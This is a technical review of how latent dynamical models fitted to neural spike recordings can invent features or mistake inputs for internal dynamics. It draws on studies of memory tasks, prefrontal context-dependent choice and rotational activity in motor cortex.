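Researchers fit these models by comparing predicted rates with recorded spikes. If the observation model is log n = C z + d and some direction v satisfies C v = 0, the latent state can move any distance along v without changing the predicted rates. These directions form the null space of C. Activity in the null space can't make the predictions worse, so the fitting procedure doesn't penalize it.

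The one-bit memory shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a fitted model has the right equation for z but also a second latent variable, h:

```
dz/dt = (z − z³ + u) / τ
dh/dt = (h − h³) / τ
rates = 10·exp(z) and 10·exp(−z)
```

The rates depend only on z, so the model predicts them perfectly and has a Rate R² of 1. But without input it has nine fixed points instead of three, because z and h can each independently be −1, 0 or +1 at a fixed point. Four of the nine are stable, so a researcher who counted attractors would conclude that the circuit stores two bits. If z and h are unrelated and vary equally, State R² and cycle-consistency are both 0.5, so the researcher could detect the problem from either score.

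In this example, h does not improve the fit, but an invisible variable can do so if it feeds into the equations for the visible ones. For instance, it could encode the time since the last pulse and adjust the predicted rates through the visible variables.

Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, found evidence that fitted models invent latent dimensions. They simulated a system with three latent variables, observed it through 12 neurons, and fitted neural ODEs with linear observation models. The fitted models reconstructed the activity best when they had more than three latent dimensions. But the effective rank of the observation model, roughly the number of latent directions that substantially affect the predicted rates, never exceeded 4. It averaged 3.74 in models with ten latent dimensions, so about six of the ten had little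 direct effect on the rates. These extra dimensions apparently improved the fit by acting on the others.

### Thirty-five models of a three-bit memory

Versteeg and colleagues used the three-bit memory to test how a model's size affects such errors. They fitted neural ODEs with 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 and 64 latent dimensions, each from five random starting points. All 35 models received the true input pulses, so incorrect inputs could not explain their errors.

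The smallest models underfitted. A model with two dimensions captured only some of the changes in a neuron's firing rate, while one with eight followed them much more closely. Reconstruction stopped improving by about 8 to 16 dimensions.

Larger models scored worse on simplicity, as measured by both State R² and cycle-consistency. To show an example of an invented feature, Versteeg and colleagues examined the eighth-largest pattern of variation in the latent activity of two models. The true latent activity predicted this pattern much less well in a 32-dimensional model than in an 8-dimensional one. Reconstruction alone would give little reason to prefer the smaller model.

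A linear model also failed on this task. Because it can't have separate stable points, it would underfit even with unlimited dimensions and data.

The evidence for invented features in the larger models comes from their latent activity, not from a count of extra fixed points. Versteeg and colleagues plotted the fixed points of models with 8 and 64 dimensions, but their metrics use latent activity and firing rates and do not compare the flow fields directly, which they list as a limitation. A low State R² therefore shows that a model contains activity the true network lacks, but not that it contains extra attractors like those of the invented bit h.

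Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge in the long run, come closer to testing the dynamics themselves. The largest exponent is positive in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow, and negative if all small differences die out. For the one-bit memory at rest near −1 or +1, the largest exponent is −20 per second, the same as the eigenvalue there.

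Fitted models with 8 to 16 dimensions best matched the true network's largest exponent. This supports choosing a medium-sized model by a criterion that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score, although simplicity had already begun to decline in this range. The largest exponent is also only one number, and it can completely fail to reveal an invented attractor. For example, the false model with the extra bit h settles into its stable states at the same rate as the true one, −20 per second. With real recordings, there is no known exponent to match.

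Another added measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often the observed and predicted activity fall within each range of values. It mostly tracked reconstruction and did not detect invented features, as one would expect of a measure that assesses only predicted activity.

For experimenters, the most useful result is that scores that can be computed without the ground truth closely followed those that require it. Across the 35 models, co-smoothing rose and fell with Rate R², and cycle-consistency with State R². A researcher could therefore look for models that do well on both co-smoothing and cycle-consistency. The test conditions were favorable, though, because the linear form of cycle-consistency assumes the same kind of observation model that generated the spikes. The right number of dimensions will also differ between datasets, and it is only one of many settings that affect whether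 a model invents features.

### A memory stored in the phase of an oscillation

Another of the toolkit's networks uses a kind of memory that may exist in the hippocampus. The network receives a steady reference oscillation and a brief pulse on one of two channels, A or B. It must then produce its own oscillation, shifted relative to the reference by a tenth of a cycle after A and six tenths after B, so the two memories are half a cycle apart.

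This is a phase code. A neuron can fire at the same average rate after A as after B and differ only in when it fires within each cycle. In a rate code, the neuron would keep firing more after one stimulus than the other. In the true network, latent activity traces a ring after either stimulus. The two rings largely overlap, and one is mainly a rotated version of the other.

Versteeg and colleagues simulated 600 neurons firing about twice a second, as in recordings from the hippocampus, and fitted LFADS models of increasing size. As the latent state grew, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fitted latent activity separated the two stimuli, which suggested a rate code. A researcher who chose the model with the best reconstruction would have picked one of the most misleading models.

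A fitted model can have a State R² of 0.92 and still contain a conspicuous feature that the true system lacks. Suppose the model reproduces the true ring perfectly but adds one latent variable that stays at +a after A and at −a after B. Activity after A and activity after B then lie on separate rings in parallel planes, as if the circuit held the memory by a constant difference in activity. If each ring has radius r, the added variable accounts for a²/(r² + a²) of the latent variance. State R² is 0.92 when this share is 8%, which puts the planes about 0.6r apart, a gap easily visible in a plot of the latent activity.

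One warning sign was visible without knowing the true network. In the fitted models, the latent activity separated the two stimuli, but the main patterns in the predicted firing rates did not. In the true network, latent activity and firing rates had the same structure. Researchers can check any fitted model for this mismatch by plotting the predicted rates next to the latent state.

None of the fitted models shown recovered the geometry of the phase code, so comparing models of different sizes would not have helped. Even the high State R² of the smaller models did not guarantee the right interpretation. Versteeg and colleagues show this failure only for LFADS, so it remains open whether other kinds of model would make the same mistake.

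### An observation model that loses no latent information

If invented features lie in latent directions that don't affect the predicted rates, one remedy is an injective, or one-to-one, observation model, which has no such directions. Any change in the latent state then changes the predicted rates, so an invented feature can worsen the fit to the data.

In their 2023 work, Versteeg and colleagues built a model called ODIN on this principle. It combines a neural ODE with an observation model that transforms the latent state in many small steps:

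```
y₀     = (z, 0, …, 0)               one entry per neuron
yₖ₊₁   = yₖ + 0.1 · h(yₖ)           for k = 0, …, 19
log n  = y₂₀
```

Here h is a neural network. The first line adds zeros to the latent state until it has as many entries as there are neurons, which loses no information. Each later step shifts the result slightly. If the shifts change gradually enough with position, two different points can never end up at the same place, and subtracting the shifts in reverse order approximately recovers the latent state. ODIN does not enforce this condition, so its observation model is only approximately injective. In tests, the reverse steps recovered the latent state with an average R² of 0.997 for three dimensions and 0.988 for ten.

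Versteeg and colleagues compared ODIN with two other neural ODEs, one with a linear observation model and one with an ordinary neural network as its observation model. The data came from the Arneodo system, which is mildly chaotic and has three variables, observed through 12 neurons whose responses ranged from nearly linear to almost step-like. With the correct number of latent dimensions, the average State R² was 0.70 for the linear version, 0.89 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for ODIN.

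The models differed most when they had too many dimensions, which is the usual risk when the true number is unknown. The ordinary network's State R² then fell quickly, while ODIN's stayed high. Another injective design gave similar results, so the benefit probably came from injectivity rather than another detail of ODIN. In the settings they tried, Versteeg and colleagues never found ODIN reconstructing the activity well but recovering the latent state poorly.

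The Arneodo system has three fixed points, and the three-dimensional versions of ODIN and the linear model both placed them roughly correctly. Of the two, only ODIN captured the eigenvalues at all three. The linear model missed the rotation around the middle point, so it misdescribed the mechanism despite placing the point about correctly. The ordinary network did about as well as ODIN on this test, so a flexible observation model was enough when the number of dimensions was correct.

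On recordings from a monkey reaching around obstacles, ODIN with ten latent dimensions scored 0.333 on co-smoothing. The linear version scored 0.287 even with 25 dimensions, and LFADS with ten scored 0.237. LFADS with 100 dimensions scored higher than ODIN. Because the true dynamics were unknown, Versteeg and colleagues treated the small number of dimensions as the main sign that ODIN's description was easier to interpret.

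A smaller latent space is not always more accurate, however. In Qian and colleagues' two-neuron feedforward chain, where the experimenter records only the second neuron, the correct model has two latent variables. The first affects the recorded neuron only through the second, so it cannot be recovered from the current firing rate. The correct model's cycle-consistency would therefore be well below 1, while the false one-variable model, which overestimates the memory, would score a perfect 1. Requiring an injective observation model would exclude the correct model.

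Requiring injectivity makes sense if the recorded neurons together reflect the whole latent state, but it can favor the wrong mechanism if important neurons are missing from the recording. ODIN also can't represent external inputs, so it treats the recorded population as a closed system.

### Why passing the test is not enough

Versteeg and colleagues call an observation model "functionally injective" if changes in the latent state noticeably change the predicted rates for the data at hand. They regard this property as necessary but not sufficient for ruling out invented features, so high cycle-consistency does not prove that a model has none.

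One reason is that an invented feature can affect the rates too weakly to detect. Suppose the extra bit h of the false memory model changes a neuron's firing rate by 0.1%. The observation model is now technically injective. But for a neuron that fires ten times a second, the random variation in the spike count falls to 0.1% of the count only after about a million spikes, or 28 hours of recording. The data from any ordinary experiment would still leave h practically unconstrained.

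The linear version of cycle-consistency deals with this by ignoring directions that account for less than 1% of the variance. For curved observation models, the toolkit uses the ODIN work's method of adding noise to the predicted rates before trying to recover the latent state, so features that depend on tiny differences in the rates disappear. ODIN withstood this noise better than the model with an ordinary network.

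False features can also occur in latent variables that affect the firing rates. In Genkin and Engel's overfitted landscapes, for example, the false wells lay along the single latent variable that set the firing rate. Cycle-consistency tests whether the rates reflect the latent state, but not whether the model has the right rule for how that state changes.

State R² can also err in the opposite direction, by being low when nothing is wrong with the model. If a fitted model's only latent variable is the cube of the true one, each true state still has exactly one counterpart, and so does each attractor. But if the true variable is spread evenly between −1 and 1, State R² is only 0.84. This harmless distortion gets a lower score than the phase-coded models, which suggested the wrong kind of memory. The toolkit includes nonlinear measures for such cases, but Versteeg and colleagues caution that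 differences in shape sometimes reflect real differences in how networks solve a task.

### A ring recovered from a third memory task

A newer method has had more success with another memory task from the toolkit. The network has to remember a direction and report it after a delay. It does so with a ring of stable fixed points, one for each direction, and the ring rotates when it is time to respond.

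*JEDI* fits a model to simulated trials of this task. The method uses a second network to generate a set of connection weights for each trial, rather than using one fixed set for all trials. The model reproduced the activity with an R² of 0.94. The fixed points of the fitted networks were arranged similarly to those of the true network, with a central point before the stimulus and an approximate ring afterward.

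This is encouraging because the comparison covers fixed points as well as activity. But the evidence is a visual match between plots that combine many trials, and each trial can have its own weights. A ring in such a plot could come from many fitted networks, each with one stable point in a different place, whereas the true network has the whole ring and can store any direction with the same weights. One could test for this difference by starting a network with the weights fitted to one trial from the states of other trials and checking whether it stores their directions too.

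Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in motor cortex, where a model with a separate input for each trial had a separate fixed point for each kind of reach. The difference matters in a memory circuit because a network that needs new weights for every direction does not explain how the direction is stored.

### Better prediction and less structure in premotor cortex

Prediction and interpretability can also conflict in real recordings, where the true dynamics are unknown. In *An orderly single-trial organization of population dynamics in premotor cortex predicts behavioral variability*, Wei, Inagaki and colleagues (2019) analyzed 55 recording sessions from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, each with 6 to 31 neurons. The mice felt the position of a pole or heard a tone, waited through a delay, and then licked left or right.

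Wei and colleagues fitted a linear model whose rules could change only when the task moved to a new stage, for example from the stimulus to the delay. They compared it with switching linear models that had two, four or eight sets of rules and could change between them at any moment. They tested the models by predicting each neuron's activity from that of the others, much as in co-smoothing. The switching models did slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant only for those with four (p = 0.02) or eight (p < 0.001) sets of rules, not two (p = 0.27).

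The simpler model still showed more clearly how trials differed. Wei and colleagues ranked trials of the same type at each moment by how far the activity lay along the direction that separates left from right choices. In the simpler model's latent space, a trial that ranked high during the stimulus tended to stay high through the delay and the response. The ranks also drifted slowly over many trials, and the latent activity before a stimulus indicated whether the mouse had been rewarded on the previous trial.

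The more flexible models predicted behavior no better and, as Wei and colleagues put it, "revealed less underlying structure in dynamics". These models often switched rules at times that matched nothing in the task. The researchers suspect that these switches were overfitted and obscured the slower patterns.

Orderly latent activity could be an artifact, since a simple model smooths the data. To test this, the researchers swapped each neuron's activity between trials of the same type, which preserved the average responses but destroyed the coordination between neurons. The trials then kept their order much less consistently. The order also survived when the model used only past activity to estimate the current state. Given these controls, the order was probably present in the recordings.

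They do not establish that the simpler model's dynamics are correct, or that the extra switches are invented features like those in the simulations. The comparison was also uneven, because the simpler model received the times of the task changes, while the others had to infer when to switch. Its advantage may therefore come from this information as much as from its simplicity.

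## Inputs mistaken for internal dynamics

All 35 models of the three-bit memory received the true input pulses. Experimenters can rarely give a model the true inputs to a real brain area, because most of that input comes from neurons they don't record. The model must then infer both the inputs and the dynamics from the same recorded activity.

### Any decay rate fits if the inputs are free

Take a latent state with a single variable:

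```
z(t+1) = a z(t) + u(t)
```

Now replace a with any other number a′ and change the inputs to

```
u′(t) = u(t) + (a − a′) z(t)
```

The new model computes a′z(t) + u(t) + (a − a′)z(t), which equals a z(t) + u(t), so its trajectory is identical to the original model's at every step.

Suppose a is 0.9, the state starts at 0, and the circuit receives one pulse of size 1. Activity then runs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. All four models below produce exactly this sequence:

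| a′ | Time constant with 10 ms steps | Inputs required | Total squared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | 95 ms | 1, 0, 0, … | 1.00 |
| 0 | no memory | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 14 ms | 1, 0.4, 0.36, … | 1.84 |
| 1 | infinite | 1, −0.1, −0.09, … | 1.05 |

Recording more neurons would not help, since the example already assumes perfect knowledge of z. Nonlinear models have the same problem. If the inputs can push the state in every direction, any flow field f′ can replace the true f, because the inputs can make up the difference. Versteeg and colleagues call it dynamical misattribution when a model's inferred inputs account for changes that the circuit's own dynamics produced, or the reverse.

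Choosing between the four models requires measuring the inputs or making an assumption about them. A common assumption is that inputs are small. Choosing the model with the smallest total squared input gives 0.9, which is correct here. But if the recorded circuit had no memory and was following a fading signal from another area, the activity would be the same, and this rule would still give 0.9, which would be wrong.

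### How LFADS divides the work

LFADS was designed to infer inputs as well as dynamics. Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *LFADS*, based this on a notion of surprise: if a powerful dynamical system can't generate the data by itself, something outside must have pushed it. Besides the encoder and the generator, the model therefore has a third network, called the controller:

```
u(t) ~ Normal(μ(t), σ²(t))     input, with μ and σ set by the controller
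g(t) = RNN(g(t−1), u(t))       generator
rates = exp(W g(t) + b)
```

At each step, the controller receives a summary of the spikes from the whole trial, including later ones, along with the generator's latest output. It can therefore compare that output with the recorded activity and correct the difference.

Ideally, the controller stays silent unless the generator fails. But a good reconstruction doesn't require this, because the controller could also supply the whole trajectory. Sussillo and colleagues limit it by restricting the number of input channels and by adding a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the inferred inputs depart from a prior distribution centered on zero. If the prior is Gaussian with variance 1, the penalty for one channel at one time step is

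```
KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)
```

An input that follows the prior incurs no penalty. An input of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3 per step, or about 231 if it is held for 100 steps. A short pulse that the generator retains incurs a much smaller penalty, but this difference matters only if the penalty has enough weight relative to reconstruction. With a weight of 10⁻⁷, holding the input for 100 steps adds almost nothing to the loss.

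The shape of the prior on the inputs matters too. Under a Gaussian prior, one input of size 5 is as probable as 25 inputs of size 1. A Student's t prior has heavier tails, so it makes the single large input much more probable than the 25 small ones. It therefore suits a circuit that receives occasional pulses, but not one that receives a steady signal.

### Accurate activity with none of the right fixed points

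Versteeg and colleagues used the three-bit memory to test the effect of the penalty. They fitted several LFADS models to the simulated spikes without supplying the input pulses. Every model used a Student's t prior, and each had a different penalty weight.

The inferred inputs were compared with all the true pulses and with only those that flip a bit, the "effective" pulses. A positive pulse changes little if the bit is already positive, so the spikes contain little evidence of it. Some models inferred inputs that resembled the effective pulses. In others, the inferred inputs resembled the state of the network, so the controller was continually supplying the generator with the values to be remembered.

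Models with accurate inputs and models with poor inputs could both produce latent activity almost identical to the true activity. But when Versteeg and colleagues searched for fixed points, only the models with accurate inputs had the expected cube of stable and unstable points. The example with poor inputs had no fixed points at the corners and no unstable ones anywhere. A researcher studying that model would conclude that the circuit has no memory of its own.

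To score the inferred inputs, Versteeg and colleagues use Input R²:

```
Input R² = Σᵢ Var(uᵢ) · R²(uᵢ, (C û + d)ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(uᵢ)
```

Here uᵢ is a true input channel, û contains the inferred inputs, and C and d define the affine map that best predicts the true inputs from the inferred ones. A score of 1 means that this map reconstructs the true inputs exactly.

Input R² improved as the penalty weight increased, until the penalty was strong enough to make the model underfit. Many models with poor Input R² still scored well on co-smoothing and cycle-consistency, the toolkit's measures for real recordings. Neither measure can be expected to detect this error, because the predicted rates and the latent state may both be correct.

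Input R² can also be misleading, because it is computed by mapping inferred inputs to true ones, and the map can ignore superfluous channels. A controller that sent the correct pulses on three channels and the stored bits on three more would score 1, even if the generator had no memory. Versteeg and colleagues reduced this risk by assuming that the number of input channels was known, which it seldom is in a brain.

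The greater limitation is that Input R² requires the true inputs, and an experimenter who had those could give them to the model instead of inferring them. The toolkit has no substitute measure for real recordings, and Versteeg and colleagues warn that a penalty weight suited to this dataset probably won't suit others. They expect that resolving the ambiguity between inputs and internal dynamics will take perturbations and simultaneous recordings from several brain areas.

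### Choosing the penalty for real recordings

The same problem occurs in models of real reaching movements. *BAND* presents a relative of LFADS that also uses behavior, and describes fits to recordings made during reaches from a central point to surrounding targets. An automatic procedure for choosing the penalty weights reduced the weight on inputs to about 10⁻⁷. The models then relied too heavily on the controller, and without the inputs it supplied they could not predict even the planned reach.

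The researchers therefore fixed the weight at 1, the value at which the training objective is a true lower bound on the likelihood of the data. They also limited the encoder for the starting state to the first 25 time bins of each trial and kept the controller from using future spikes. They wanted these constraints to make the starting state represent the planned target and the inferred inputs represent corrections during the movement.

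This is a reasonable way to study corrections if the division is right. But the division was partly built into the model, so finding it afterwards is weak evidence that motor cortex generates the planned part of the movement internally.

In their work on ODIN, Versteeg and colleagues point out that models whose observation model isn't one-to-one may contain extra latent features that account for the effects of inputs. For example, if a pulse always arrives half a second into the trial, a model without inputs can contain a latent variable that tracks time and has no effect on the predicted rates until the pulse is due. The model then predicts the response perfectly but represents an outside event as part of the circuit's dynamics.

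### When the inputs are known but explain too much

Knowing the correct inputs may not be enough to reveal the dynamics, as another of the toolkit's tasks shows. In this task, a network moves the hand of a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles to random targets, correcting for occasional bumps. Its inputs are the target, a start signal, the hand's position, and each muscle's length and velocity.

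Versteeg and colleagues gave all these inputs to three kinds of fitted model: LFADS, another recurrent network and a linear model. All three appeared to capture the main structure of the true latent activity. The linear model had failed on the much simpler three-bit memory, so its success here was suspicious. The inputs were so rich that a model could copy much of the structure from them without having the right dynamics.

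Feedback makes it harder to separate the effects of inputs from those of internal dynamics, because the network's commands move the arm, and the arm's movement changes the network's inputs. Suppose the true rule is z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + 0.4 u(t), where z is the activity and u is the input, and the arm always returns u(t) = z(t). The activity is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and any two coefficients that add up to 0.9 fit equally well. A bump to the hand helps because it changes u without first changing z. The more the inputs vary independently of the activity in this way, the better a model can separate the two effects.

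*BRAID* (2025) uses measured inputs in this way. It trains input-driven recurrent networks to fit current activity and forecast future activity, prioritizing dynamics related to behavior. In simulations, the method learned the correct internal dynamics. In recordings from motor cortex, including the measured sensory stimuli improved the fit and the forecasts. However, such a model can separate internal dynamics only from the inputs it receives.

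### Two explanations of a flexible choice

The tradeoff between inputs and internal dynamics is central to a long-running question about the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps animals follow changing rules. In one experiment, two monkeys watched a cloud of moving, colored dots for 750 ms. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main direction of motion or the main color and ignore the other feature.

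In 2013 Mante and colleagues found that evidence about the irrelevant feature still seemed to reach the prefrontal cortex. They therefore proposed that the cortex receives both kinds of evidence in both contexts and selects the relevant one through its recurrent dynamics. An artificial network trained on the task worked this way and produced broadly similar activity.

A system with two variables shows how such selection can work:

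```
choice(t+1)  = choice(t) + k · sensory(t)
sensory(t+1) = 0.5 · sensory(t)
```

The choice variable holds its value, as on a line attractor, while the sensory variable halves at each time step. Each step also adds k times the sensory variable to the choice variable, so a pulse that sets the sensory variable to 1 eventually moves the choice variable by k(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2k. If k is 0.5 when the feature is relevant and 0 when it is not, the same pulse affects the choice only when the feature is relevant. Here the dynamics change between contexts while the input stays the same, but a circuit could get the same result by keeping k at 0.5 and changing the input.

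Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani compared these explanations in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024) by fitting linear dynamical systems to the same monkeys' recordings. The data were the average responses of 727 neurons or small clusters in one monkey and 574 in the other. One class of models used a different dynamics matrix A in each context but the same input matrix B, and another class did the reverse. The researchers inferred the input signals u from the data, with a small penalty on strong inputs so that the model couldn't rely on inputs alone.

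They tested each model by predicting the responses to combinations of motion and color left out of the fit. In the monkey they describe in most detail, the two classes did about equally well. Models in which both A and B could change did no better, and models in which only the starting state could change did much worse. So something beyond the starting state must differ between contexts, but the data don't determine whether it is the dynamics or the inputs.

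The tie between the models is not due to poor fits. They accounted for only 27% of the variance, but the responses were unsmoothed and included weakly active neurons. A more flexible model, which let an input affect activity at any later time in any way, did little better.

The model with changing inputs had seemed unlikely because sensory activity looked similar in both contexts, but the changes it required were small. The motion input was 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the color input was 22% weaker. Their directions in the latent space shifted by about 33 and 25 degrees, respectively. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that attention has effects of comparable size in some studies of sensory areas. When they plotted the model's activity along the directions used in the 2013 study, the sensory signals still looked largely stable.

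They also fitted both classes to an artificial network designed to receive the same inputs in both contexts. Again the classes fitted equally well, so the comparison couldn't identify the right mechanism even though it was known. The incorrect model did show warning signs, including a very large number of latent dimensions and extreme amplification of some signals, but neither class showed such signs in the monkey data.

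Some conclusions held for both model classes. Both had many slow patterns, and the slowest lasted longer than the trial. In both, evidence for a choice first appeared in patterns that rotated and faded within about 140 to 224 ms, then moved into more persistent ones. This agreement makes the two phases more credible, although both classes assume linear dynamics and penalize inputs in the same way. The two phases were less distinct in the second monkey's data.

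The two classes do predict different responses to stimulation. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated a brief perturbation of the activity at the start of a trial. In models with changing dynamics, the effects of some perturbations grew before they faded, while in models with changing inputs the effects only decayed. Models in which both could change fell in between. The difference was consistent across 100 fits of each class, but it was much clearer in the whole population's activity than in the decision-related part. Briefly removing the motion or color signal produced only subtle differences between the classes, so stimulating the cortex would be a better test than changing the visual stimulus.

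### Using the differences between trials

Ordinary recordings contain small natural perturbations, because activity varies even between trials with the same stimulus. A method called residual dynamics uses this variation. Suppose every trial k of one type receives the same input u(t) plus its own random disturbance:

```
zₖ(t+1) = a zₖ(t) + u(t) + eₖ(t)
```

Subtracting the average over trials removes u(t) and leaves the residual rₖ, the trial's deviation from the average:

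```
rₖ(t+1) = a rₖ(t) + eₖ(t)
```

The residuals, which are each trial's deviations from the average, can distinguish models that predict the same average. If a is 0.9, a trial that is 0.2 above average should still be about 0.18 above average one step later. If the circuit has no memory and just follows a fading input, the expected deviation one step later is zero. With many neurons, regressing the residuals on those one step earlier gives a matrix that describes how deviations decay and rotate at each time in the trial.

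This method requires simultaneous recordings and many trials. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues couldn't apply it because most of the neurons in their data were recorded at different times. The method also needs a correction for measurement noise, which would otherwise make deviations seem to fade too quickly. Because the subtraction removes any steady drift along with the input, the residuals show how activity returns to its average path but not where the circuit's fixed points are.

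The most important assumption concerns the random part of the input. The method treats it as unrelated from one moment to the next, but fluctuations from another brain area may last. Let that area's fluctuations shrink by a factor λ₁ per step, and let the recorded area's own factor be λ₂. In the long run, the regression gives

```
λ_estimated = (λ₁ + λ₂) / (1 + λ₁λ₂)
```

If the recorded area has no memory (λ₂ = 0), the estimate equals λ₁, so the method assigns the other area's memory to the recorded one. If λ₁ is 0.9 and λ₂ is 0.5, the estimate is about 0.97. With 10 ms steps, the areas' time constants are 95 and 14 ms, but the estimated time constant is about 285 ms. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the two areas' dynamics would give the same estimate.

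In monkeys that judged the motion of dots and answered with an eye movement, the residuals indicated that prefrontal dynamics were stable throughout the trial. They also suggested that rotations in the average activity around the time of the eye movement came from inputs. Lasting input fluctuations usually make a circuit look slower and less stable than it is, so the finding of stability is more reliable than any particular estimate of a time constant.

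### Different solutions in different animals

The search for the prefrontal mechanism assumes that animals doing the same task use the same mechanism. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in rats. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of rapid clicks, each high or low in pitch and from the left or right. Depending on the context, they had to report either which side more clicks came from or which pitch was more common.

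Pagan and colleagues assumed that the animals accumulate evidence along a line attractor whose direction in neural space, the choice axis, is the same in both contexts. If a click pushes the activity by a vector i, its lasting effect along this axis is s·i, where the selection vector s summarizes the recurrent dynamics. In the two-variable system above, s is (1, 2k), with the choice variable first. The difference that context makes to this lasting effect is a sum of three terms:

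```
Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi⊥ + s̄·Δi∥ + Δs·ī
```

Δ means the value when the feature is relevant minus the value when it is irrelevant, and a bar means the average of the two. The input can change at right angles to the choice axis (Δi⊥) or along it (Δi∥), or the dynamics can change (Δs). The two-variable system can use any of these. In each row below, a click has a lasting effect of 1 when relevant and 0 when irrelevant:

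| What changes when the feature is irrelevant | Difference in the choice variable after 0, 1 and 2 steps |
|---|---|
| Dynamics: k falls from 0.5 to 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
| Input at right angles: the click no longer reaches the sensory variable | 0, 0.5, 0.75 |
| Input along the axis: the click also pushes the choice variable by −1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with many mixtures of these mechanisms. All performed the task and produced average activity that resembled the recordings, so that resemblance is weak evidence for any one mixture. As with memory tasks, ordinary training favored one kind of solution, and most of the 1,000 networks trained this way relied mainly on changes in dynamics. The researchers also found that the coordinates used to analyze the 2013 network could not have revealed a change in its inputs.

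The response to individual clicks was more informative. In recordings of 3,495 neurons from seven rats, the effect of context appeared almost immediately in some animals and gradually in others. This timing even differed between location and pitch within the same rat, with no apparent relation between the two.

These differences should also affect behavior. If context changes a click's effect immediately, the change should influence the choice equally whether the click comes early or late. If the change develops gradually, clicks just before the decision should have nearly the same influence in both contexts. To test this, Pagan and colleagues measured neural responses to clicks in the first half of the sound and the behavioral influence of clicks in the second half. The two measures correlated strongly, as predicted (r = −0.73, p < 0.01), but the comparison used only 14 points, two from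 each rat. For location or pitch alone, the correlation was similarly strong but less certain.

Fitting each animal separately makes sense because they vary, and a model of their pooled activity could describe a mixture that no individual uses. However, the recordings show only how quickly context takes effect. A change in dynamics and a change in input at right angles to the choice axis can look identical along that axis (first two rows of the table). Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate changes in dynamics from changes in input. Very fast recurrent dynamics could also be mistaken for an immediate change in input.

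They suggest that larger simultaneous recordings, analyzed with LFADS or a similar method, could help estimate the selection vector in each context. The penalty on inferred inputs would then matter again, as it did in the three-bit memory. Knowing the exact time of every click would constrain the inputs but not show how other brain areas transform the sound before it reaches the frontal cortex.

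## Rotating activity in motor cortex

For more than a decade, researchers have disagreed about whether the activity in motor cortex during a reach comes from the cortex's own dynamics or from signals that keep arriving throughout the movement. Much of the dispute concerns a pattern that Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) described in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. As a monkey reaches, the state of the neural population briefly rotates, as if the cortex were producing a rhythm.

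### How jPCA finds a rotation

Churchland and colleagues analyzed 469 single neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, plus 364 single neurons or small clusters from electrode arrays in two of them. The nine datasets covered between 27 and 108 kinds of reach each, some straight and some curving around barriers. For every neuron and every kind of reach, the researchers averaged the firing rate over trials. They then applied a method they called jPCA:

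1. For each neuron, subtract its average response over all kinds of reach, which leaves only the differences between reaches.
2. Find the six strongest patterns in what remains by principal component analysis (PCA), so that six numbers x describe the population at each moment.
3. Fit the rule dx/dt = M x to 200 ms of activity, starting when preparation gives way to movement, with M restricted to antisymmetric matrices.
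4. Plot the activity in the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest.

In an antisymmetric matrix, each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. With two variables, this leaves only one possible rule:

```
dx₁/dt = −ω x₂
dx₂/dt =  ω x₁
```

The state circles the origin at ω radians per second, staying at a constant distance from it. In the two monkeys trained to reach at different speeds, the fastest fitted rotations ran at 8.8 to 13.5 radians per second, or about 1.4 to 2.1 cycles per second.

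In every dataset, the activity rotated in the same direction for all kinds of reach, even opposite ones. The plane found by jPCA contained 28% of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). Most datasets had two or three such planes at right angles to one another, rotating at different speeds, and together these planes accounted for 50–70% of the variance.

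The antisymmetric matrix also fitted the data nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix. This shows that rotation dominates whatever a linear rule can capture, but doesn't show how well a linear rule describes the activity overall. If an unrestricted matrix explained 50% of the variance in dx/dt and an antisymmetric one explained 45%, the ratio would be 0.9, even though neither matrix described the activity very well.

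### A generator started by preparation

Churchland and colleagues suggested that motor cortex works like the circuits that produce rhythmic movements such as swimming. While the monkey waits for the signal to move, preparatory activity puts the population in a particular starting state. The population's dynamics then rotate the activity from that state, which produces the rising and falling signals that the muscles need.

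To show that this could work, they simulated a generator with one fast and one slow rotation. Only the size and starting phase of the rotations changed between kinds of reach. The sum of the two rotations matched the recorded activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The generator also explained the surprising finding that the monkeys' faster reaches came with larger rotations, not faster ones.

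Activity did not rotate consistently in simulated neurons that followed only the hand's velocity, in simulated neurons that followed a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, or in the recorded muscles. Churchland and colleagues wrote that the circuit producing the rotation might lie entirely within the cortex or might loop through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain.

### A perfect rotation without any connections

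A rotation equation can fit a population exactly even if no neuron affects any other. Suppose that each of N neurons follows its own external signal, and that the signals are identical apart from their timing:

```
rᵢ(t) = cos(ωt − φᵢ)
```

If the phases φᵢ are spread evenly around the circle, the population's activity lies in a plane. Its two principal components can be written as

```
x₁ = (2/N) Σᵢ rᵢ cos φᵢ = cos ωt
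x₂ = (2/N) Σᵢ rᵢ sin φᵢ = sin ωt
```

Differentiating x₁ and x₂ gives dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁, which is the rule jPCA fits. With four neurons at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, x₁ is half the difference between the first and third neurons, and x₂ is half the difference between the second and fourth.

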